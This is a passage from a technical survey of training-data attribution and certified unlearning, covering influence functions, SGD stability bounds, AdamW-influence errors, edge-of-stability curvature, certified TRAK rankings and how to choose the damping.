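remaining gradient ≤ 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1))

Here C bounds the length of each example's gradient, γ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss's second derivative, and no input is longer than 1. Dividing by the curvature λ(n − 1) gives a distance of order 1/n² from the retrained weights, as in the derivation above. For least squares, γ is zero and the removal is exact.

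A small distance from the retrained model isn't enough to certify removal. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each training example determines its own weight, which is zero if the example was never in the data. A removal procedure that leaves the weight tiny but not zero still reveals that the example was there. They therefore require that the removal procedure and retraining produce any given set of models with nearly the same probability, within a factor of e^ε. They do this by adding a random linear term to the training loss to hide the gradient that remains after removal. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) also warns that even a small remaining gradient can leak information.

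Attribution only requires predicting the retrained model's output, which is a weaker requirement than removing every detectable trace of the example. An output with a modest Lipschitz constant changes little when the parameters change little, so a Newton step that ends close to the retrained model predicts the output well even if a detectable trace remains.

The general bound can be too loose to use. For logistic regression, C is 1 and γ is 1/4, so the bound is 1/(λ²(n − 1)). With λ = 0.001 and about 10,000 examples, it is 100, even though the remaining gradient would be at most 2 if we didn't update the model at all. Guo and colleagues therefore compute a second bound from the actual data and update. On handwritten digits, this second bound was several orders of magnitude smaller than the general one but still well above the true value.

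The algorithm adds up these bounds over successive removals and retrains from scratch when the total exceeds what the noise can hide. For a ten-class scene classifier built from a dataset of a million images, the noise and a stronger penalty reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% but allowed more than 10,000 removals before retraining. Each removal took less than 1/250 of the computation needed to retrain. Only the classifier's last layer was trained on the private data, using features from a network pre-trained on public images. The method doesn't support non-convex losses.

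*Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and Ban, 2025) drops the requirement of an invertible Hessian. It studies how the set of solutions moves when the training inputs change, and proves a local Lipschitz bound for each layer of a fully connected network with rectified linear units. The analysis doesn't cover removing examples, and the bound doesn't determine which solution training will find. In the paper's example, the model w₁w₂x fits the data whenever w₁w₂ = 2. After a small change to the inputs, it fits whenever w₁w₂ = 2.5. Some of the new solutions are close to the old solution (1, 2), but retraining could also end at (10, 0.25).

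### Algorithmic stability

Another way to avoid assuming a unique minimum is to follow the training steps. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, study algorithmic stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result of training. They wanted to explain why trained models work on new data, but their proof also bounds the effect of retraining.

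Two runs of stochastic gradient descent use datasets that differ in one example. Both start from the same parameters, process examples in the same random order, and use step size η.

- With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that the datasets share. If the losses are only smooth, the distance between the runs grows by a factor of at most 1 + ηβ. If the losses are convex and η is at most 2/β, it doesn't grow. If each loss also has curvature of at least γ and η is at most 1/β, it shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ηγ.
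- With probability 1/n, a step uses the example that differs. Each run moves by at most ηG, so the distance grows by at most 2ηG.

Repeating this over T steps gives the bounds below. The numbers are for G = β = 1, γ = 0.5, η = 0.01 and n = 50,000.

| Loss | Bound on the expected distance | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 2G/(γn) | 0.00008 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |
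| Convex | 2GηT/n | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| Only smooth | (2G/(βn))((1 + ηβ)ᵀ − 1), where T is an exponent | 0.006 | 0.84 | about 17,600 |

Without convexity, the bound becomes useless after 2,000 steps, or 4% of one pass through the data, because the loss can curve downwards. Two runs on either side of a ridge move apart, and each step multiplies the distance between them. The bound assumes they separate at the maximum rate on every step, which may not happen in real training.

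Hardt and colleagues obtain a better result for non-convex losses by requiring the step size to shrink. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and step t has size at most c/t, the expected change in the loss on any example is at most of order T^(βc/(βc+1))/n. The two runs are identical until they reach the example that differs, and the probability that this has happened by step m is at most m/n. The difference therefore tends to appear late, when the steps are already small. A step size that is constant or shrinks more slowly than 1/t doesn't satisfy this condition.

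Stability bounds limit the size of an example's effect but don't predict it, and they can't rank examples because they are the same for every example. Under strong convexity, the stability bound shrinks like 1/n, so scoring every example zero would give an error of at most that order. The influence function improves on this because its error shrinks like 1/n². For a non-convex loss, neither argument gives a comparable guarantee.

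Hardt and colleagues also show that common additions to stochastic gradient descent, such as weight decay and dropout, tighten their bounds. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) covers the variant with momentum, where each step also depends on earlier gradients.

### Errors in following a training run

Trajectory-based attribution follows the same steps but estimates an example's effect instead of bounding it. Suppose training used example z at step s and ended at step T. SGD-influence, a method that Satoshi Hara and colleagues introduced in 2019, estimates how the loss on a test example z′ would change if that step had left out z:

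η_s ∇L(z′, θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇L(z, θ_s)

Here H_t is the Hessian for the batch at step t. Each factor I − η_tH_t carries the parameter shift through one later step. In a direction with curvature −β, the factor equals 1 + η_tβ, the same stretch that weakens the non-convex stability bound. The estimate uses the curvature along the actual run, so it doesn't have to assume the worst case.

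Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, divide the errors of such estimates into three kinds.

- **Configuration errors** arise when the formula doesn't match the training procedure, for example because it assumes a different optimiser.
- **Algorithm errors** come from approximations such as the first-order expansion.
- **System errors** come from rounding and from graphics processors that don't give exactly the same result each time. Retraining has these errors too.

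Deng and colleagues found that assuming the wrong optimiser was the most important configuration error. SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train most current models with AdamW. AdamW divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, so leaving out one example also changes the divisor at later steps. Their method, AdamW-influence, perturbs the gradient at step s and tracks the effect on the parameters and on AdamW's running averages of gradients and squared gradients.

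They tested both methods by removing an example from a single training step and repeating the rest of the run. This measures the full leave-one-out effect only if training uses the example once. The table shows rank correlations between estimated and actual effects at the highest and lowest learning rates (step sizes η) they tested.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
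|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

AdamW-influence was better in every case, but using the right optimiser didn't always make the estimates good. The largest relative improvement, for the convolutional network at the higher rate, raised the correlation only from 0.015 to 0.090. For Llama at the higher rate, AdamW-influence still ranked examples poorly.

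Most of the remaining error came from the first-order expansion. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the removal and the end of training. For removals close to the end, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly on both digit networks at all three learning rates tested. The model also changes less over a given number of steps at a lower learning rate, so part of the higher correlation at lower rates may reflect that there is less training to account for.

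Deng and colleagues derive a proxy for this error that needs no retraining. For parameter i, the error added at step t is roughly proportional to

η_t(‖u_t‖²/√v_{t,i} + [H_tu_t]ᵢ²/v_{t,i})

where u_t is the estimated shift in the parameters and v_{t,i} is AdamW's running average of squared gradients. The proxy carries these errors forward to the end of training and adds them up. As in the convex derivation, the error grows with the square of the shift. On the two digit networks, the proxy had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error in the estimated parameter shift.

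The proxy can therefore identify which examples have the least reliable estimates, but it doesn't bound any error. It also measures error in the parameters, and a large parameter error matters little if the output barely depends on the affected parameters.

The same trade-off affects the choice of training data. Deng and colleagues selected examples during training by estimating their effect on a validation loss K steps later. A larger K captures more of an example's later effect, but the estimate accumulates more error. On handwritten digits, the best of the four values of K they tried was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

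## Whether neural networks meet the assumptions, and how large the constants are

The bounds on stability and on retraining error assume the same four limits: on gradient length, the smoothness of the losses, the rate at which the Hessian changes, and the smallest curvature of the objective. The three-point line meets all four for slopes between 1 and 2. Neural networks don't meet them over all possible parameters, so a guarantee can cover only a region around one trained model. Its usefulness depends on the size of the constants in that region.

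### Gradients that jump or grow without limit

Deep networks multiply weights from different layers, so their derivatives with respect to the weights have no global limit. For example, the model abx has derivative bx with respect to a, which grows without limit as b grows.

Many networks also use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, describe the pattern of active units as a piecewise constant function of the parameters and the input. The gradient can jump wherever that pattern changes. Take

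f(x) = a max(0, x + c)

with a = 1. At x = 1, the gradient with respect to a and c is (0.001, 1) when c = −0.999 and (0, 0) when c = −1.001. If the training and test inputs are both 1, moving c by 0.002 changes the product of their output gradients from 1 to 0. An even smaller move across c = −1 has almost the same effect, so no finite β exists there. HD-Explain's scores can jump too, because the slope of f with respect to x also drops from 1 to 0.

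A bound can still hold within a distance δ if no unit switches on or off within that distance. For gradient products, this condition has to hold only for the training example and the test input. An influence score contains the Hessian of the whole training set, so the condition has to hold for every training example as well. With 50,000 images and 10,000 units, there are 500 million unit inputs, and some are almost certain to be very close to zero, where units switch. A single switch changes only one example's share of the Hessian, so the practical effect may be small even though the assumption fails. Smooth activation functions such as tanh avoid the jumps that switching causes.

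*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product attention, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different words, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its inputs. If one word's vector is zero, the model attends equally to all the words, and parts of the derivative grow with the variance of the other words' vectors, which has no upper limit. This matters most for HD-Explain, whose bound requires a limit on input gradients. For bounded inputs, *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) derives a finite constant that depends on the diameter of the set of possible inputs. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so the inputs to its first attention layer are bounded, but the constant may still be large.

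### Flat directions and negative curvature

Influence functions need positive curvature in every direction, but large networks often have too many parameters for this to be possible. The Gauss-Newton Hessian is a sum of one term per training example, and each term has nonzero curvature in at most as many directions as the model has outputs. With 50,000 images and ten classes, the sum has nonzero curvature in at most 500,000 directions. A network with 11 million parameters therefore has at least 10.5 million directions with zero curvature, so μ = 0.

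Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, measured the curvature of a language model with 150 million parameters at several points in training. In the tail of the Gauss-Newton spectrum, eigenvalues were roughly inversely proportional to their rank, so the 10,000,000th largest was about a hundredth the size of the 100,000th largest. The true Hessian also had negative eigenvalues. After rescaling for the Adam optimiser, these were as large as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 and much larger at 1,024.

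Damping fixes both problems, but if a method uses the true Hessian, a λ large enough to outweigh the most negative curvature may also erase most of the differences between directions.

### The edge of stability

Smoothness fails less obviously, because the largest curvature depends on how the developer trains the model. On a quadratic objective with curvature a, each gradient step of size η multiplies the signed distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa. For the three-point line, a = 6, so a step size of 0.1 shrinks the distance to 0.4 of its previous value. A step size of 0.35 multiplies it by −1.1, so the line's slope jumps back and forth across the minimum, landing further away each time. Gradient descent on this objective diverges when a is greater than 2/η.

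Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that gradient descent on the full training set drives neural networks to this threshold. They trained a small tanh network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01. The largest curvature, which they call sharpness, rose until it reached 200. The parameters then began to oscillate and the loss spiked, but training didn't diverge. Sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over longer periods. In another run, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through, and sharpness immediately began to rise again.

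The sharpness that Cohen and colleagues measured sets a minimum for β, because it is the curvature of the average loss, and an average can't curve more than its most curved part. If sharpness is 200, at least one example's loss has β ≥ 200. A smaller step size doesn't solve the problem, because it allows sharpness to rise further. For a VGG image classifier trained with infinitesimally small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

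The finished model may be flatter than the threshold suggests. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually fell at the end of training, because the loss has little curvature where predictions are confident. In a two-class model, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the raw score is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. However, β has to cover every training example, including those whose predictions are still uncertain.

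Developers usually train on small random batches, and then the sharpness of the full loss settles below 2/η. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive the size of the gap:

gap ≈ ηsσ²/(4r)

Here r is the rate at which training raises sharpness, s is the strength of the force that lowers it, and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise in the direction of greatest curvature. Smaller batches make gradients noisier, which lowers sharpness.

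This doesn't lower the minimum for β, because the quantity that reaches 2/η is Batch Sharpness, the average curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. If the average is 2/η, some batch has at least that much curvature, and so does some example in it. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) also warns that full-batch sharpness can be misleading, since each step follows the loss on a different sample.

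But the threshold doesn't always indicate a network's curvature. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers and step sizes from 0.0000001 upwards. Sharpness followed the reciprocal rule only at high step sizes. At lower ones, it followed a curve that differed between architectures but was almost the same for every optimiser once the step sizes were adjusted for momentum. In some runs, sharpness never rose above its initial value.

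For language models, Meterez and colleagues approximated the loss around saved checkpoints by a quadratic and varied the step size and batch size. They conclude that most training happens at an edge of stability, with gradient noise setting the limit at small and medium batch sizes. But with Adam, the limit applies to curvature after the optimiser has rescaled each parameter, so the learning rate doesn't give the β of the original loss.

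The edge of stability also requires the Hessian to change. Liao and colleagues explain that as the oscillations grow, the third derivative of the loss pushes the parameters towards regions of lower curvature. If ρ were zero, as it is for the three-point line, curvature couldn't fall and training would diverge. Liao and colleagues assume that third derivatives are bounded near the training path, a local version of the Lipschitz-Hessian condition.

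### Bounds around a single model

None of these failures rules out a local guarantee. Parameter stability concerns only models within δ of the trained one, and an auditor rarely needs to know how scores would behave at parameters the model will never have.

Meterez and colleagues provide some support for working locally. They replaced a language model's loss with a quadratic approximation around a checkpoint and continued training on it. Starting from 90% of the way through training, the approximation predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for another 8.4% to 10% of the training budget, depending on the batch size. Starting from the halfway point, it was that accurate for at most 1.9% of the budget. Late in training, a quadratic with fixed curvature therefore describes the loss well in the directions that training takes. However, a stability bound has to hold in every direction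 and for each example's gradient, but the experiment tested only the overall loss.

According to *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018), the Lipschitz constant of a function with a single output is the largest length of its gradient anywhere in the domain. Measuring the gradient only at the trained parameters therefore isn't enough to find the constant. The table shows what a local bound on damped influence scores requires.

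| Constant | Value at the trained parameters | Extending it to distance δ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length G | One gradient per example | Add βδ |
| Smoothness β | Largest curvature of each example's loss | Add δ times the Lipschitz constant of that loss's Hessian |
| Smallest curvature μ | At least λ for a damped Gauss-Newton Hessian | Still at least λ |
| Lipschitz Hessian ρ | Third derivatives of the objective | Requires a limit on third derivatives throughout the region |

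Everything depends on the bound in the last row and on the same bound for individual losses. Comparing the Hessians at two nearby points gives a lower bound on ρ, but no finite number of comparisons proves an upper bound.

Even measuring the curvature at one point takes a lot of computation. To estimate one spectrum, Meterez and colleagues multiplied the Hessian by 1,200 vectors, using 10 million tokens of text each time. Storing the intermediate vectors took about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 H100 processors. This resolved curvatures up to about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest, but not smaller ones.

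A direction whose curvature is less than about a millionth of the largest is therefore hard to tell apart from a flat one, so a guarantee has to rely on damping rather than on a measured μ.

Proofs that work layer by layer do cover a whole region, but their constants grow quickly. For inputs, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the standard bound, which multiplies the largest stretching factors of all the layers. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) notes that this product is known to be loose. For parameters, *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) proves a bound for networks of rectified linear units whose weights lie between −1 and 1. If no parameter moves by more than Δ, the output changes by at most

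Δ(h + 1)(p₀ + 1)(p₁ + 1) … (pₕ + 1)

where h is the number of hidden layers, p₀ the number of inputs and p₁ to pₕ the widths of the hidden layers. With 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 200 units, the constant is about 95 million. A third layer of 200 units raises it to about 25 billion.

Gonon and colleagues obtain a tighter bound by measuring the distance between two networks differently. They multiply the weights along each path from input to output and add up the differences between the two networks' products. Rescaling a unit doesn't change these products, so networks that differ only by rescaling are at distance zero. The bound covers modern image classifiers but not attention, and it holds only if no parameter changes sign between the two networks. If one network is a copy of the other with all its weights rounded towards zero, two forward passes are enough to compute the distance.

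This approach can't produce a stability bound for gradient products, because rescaling changes those scores while the path distance stays at zero. Like the layer-by-layer bound, it bounds changes in outputs, but attribution scores depend on gradients. Output bounds can still help with HD-Explain, which requires the predicted class to stay the same. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) uses a Lipschitz constant in the parameters to calculate how far the weights must move before a prediction can change.

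### When a bound permits any score

Relative to the largest possible influence score, G²/μ, the stability constant is 2β/G + ρ/μ. For example, if G = 1, β = 200, ρ = 1,000 and μ = 0.001, the relative constant is 400 + 1,000,000. The value of β matches a step size of 0.01 at the edge of stability, and the other values are arbitrary. With these values, the bound allows a parameter shift of one millionth to change a score by as much as the largest possible score. For a shift of two millionths, it allows a change from the highest possible score to the lowest, so it no longer rules anything out.

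Damping replaces μ with μ + λ.

| Damping λ | Largest possible score | Relative constant | Shift that permits a change of 1% of the largest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,400 | 0.00000001 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 91,309 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,399 | 0.000007 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 410 | 0.00002 |

More damping can't bring the constant below 400, the value for gradient products. If a developer rounds ten million parameters to four decimal places, the typical error in each is about 0.00003, and together these errors move the parameters a distance of about 0.09. Even with damping of λ = 100, the bound then allows a change 37 times as large as the largest possible score.

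The scores can be stable even when the bound is vacuous, because the bound assumes that the rounding error points in the worst direction, while real rounding errors point in an almost random one. If an example's loss has a curvature of 200 in one direction and none in the others, the rounding error in that direction is typically 0.00003, which changes the gradient by about 0.006. The smoothness bound allows a change of 18. Recomputing the scores for the rounded model is a better way for the developer to find out whether rounding changes them.

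### Certified rankings under changes to the data

Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, report what they believe are the first non-vacuous certified bounds for neural network attribution. Their guarantee covers changes to the training distribution, not to the parameters. They put an interval around each TRAK score that should contain the score for every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of the training data. If two intervals don't overlap, the ranking of the two scores is certified.

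Li and colleagues used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fitted only its last layer, with 5,130 parameters, to CIFAR-10. The TRAK score is φ(test)ᵀQ⁻¹φ(zᵢ), where φ is an example's gradient and Q is the average of φφᵀ over the training set, plus damping. The largest eigenvalue of Q was 271,000 times the smallest. Inverting Q stretches the directions with the smallest eigenvalues the most, and they report that this increased the Lipschitz constant about 10,000-fold, an effect they call spectral amplification. With ordinary Euclidean distances, they couldn't certify any pair.

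Their remedy is to measure distances between examples with Q⁻¹ as well:

distance(z, z′) = √[(φ(z) − φ(z′))ᵀQ⁻¹(φ(z) − φ(z′))]

A small change in a direction where the training data hardly vary now counts as a large distance, which offsets the stretching.

| Distance | Lipschitz constant | Certified pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 77,100,000 | 0% |
| Based on Q⁻¹ | 1,010,000 | 68.7% |

The constant fell by a factor of 76, although the theory predicted about 500. With 5,000 training images instead of 50,000, the constant fell by a factor of 3,015.

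The guarantees in the two rows aren't directly comparable, because a given ε covers different changes to the data under each distance. The smallest eigenvalue of Q was about 0.0001 and the largest about 27, so one unit of the new distance corresponds to a Euclidean change of 0.01 in the least variable direction and 5.2 in the most variable one. The new guarantee covers much less change in the directions that made the old one fail. This is reasonable on the assumption that real data rarely change in those directions.

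The amplification of 10,000 also depends on the damping, which was 0.0001. Li and colleagues' implementation uses loss gradients, and in the last layer of a classifier these always sum to zero across the classes. Some directions therefore have no variance, so the smallest eigenvalue of Q equals the damping, and the inverse of that eigenvalue is 10,000. With damping of 0.01, the amplification would have been 100.

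The guarantee also doesn't extend to parameter stability. For convex models, Li and colleagues account for how new data shift the parameters and therefore the gradients. For the neural network, they keep the gradients fixed at the trained parameters and let only Q change with the data. The certificate doesn't cover a model after someone has rounded its parameters or trained it further.

### Choosing the damping

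K and Søgaard inverted the Hessians of their small networks exactly and found that slight changes in the damping λ altered the influence scores a lot. The choice of λ therefore affects the explanation as well as the guarantee.

More damping always lowers the stability constant, but its effect on accuracy depends on the starting point. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, tested common attribution methods with a range of settings. In one case, raising the damping λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the linear datamodeling score of influence functions. The score typically rose with λ to a single peak and then fell. More damping therefore improves both stability and accuracy up to the peak, after which it improves stability but reduces accuracy.

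The best damping strength λ varied with the dataset, the model and other settings. Park and colleagues could not explain why TRAK became less accurate when they compressed the gradients less. Wang and colleagues found that the cause was too little damping. With a suitable λ, compressing the gradients less improved accuracy.

Finding the peak directly would require retraining many models. Wang and colleagues instead calculate an indicator from the trained model alone. Let g be the gradient of the test output and F the average of the training gradients' outer products, which stands in for the Hessian. For k = 1, 2 and 3, compute

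tₖ = gᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏFg

and then

ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃).

The indicator ξ lies between 0 and 1. The rule is to average ξ over a set of test examples for each candidate λ and choose the λ whose average is closest to 0.5.

The theory behind the rule is incomplete. Wang and colleagues prove that more damping improves a version of the linear datamodeling score as long as ξ is below a threshold that can't be calculated without retraining. They use 0.5 instead because it worked in their experiments, and 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. Across six combinations of data, model and gradient compression, the rule generally gave much better scores than no damping and often came close to the best λ. Setting λ to a fixed quantile of F's eigenvalues didn't work consistently.

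With a single parameter, ξ equals 1 for every λ, so the rule doesn't determine a value for the three-point line. Every λ gives the same ranking in that example, and the linear datamodeling score depends only on rankings. But damping shrinks the numerical predictions, which were already too small without it, so anyone who needs the size of an effect can't rely on a λ chosen this way. A stability guarantee may require raising λ beyond the peak, and measuring the resulting loss of accuracy would require retraining some models.
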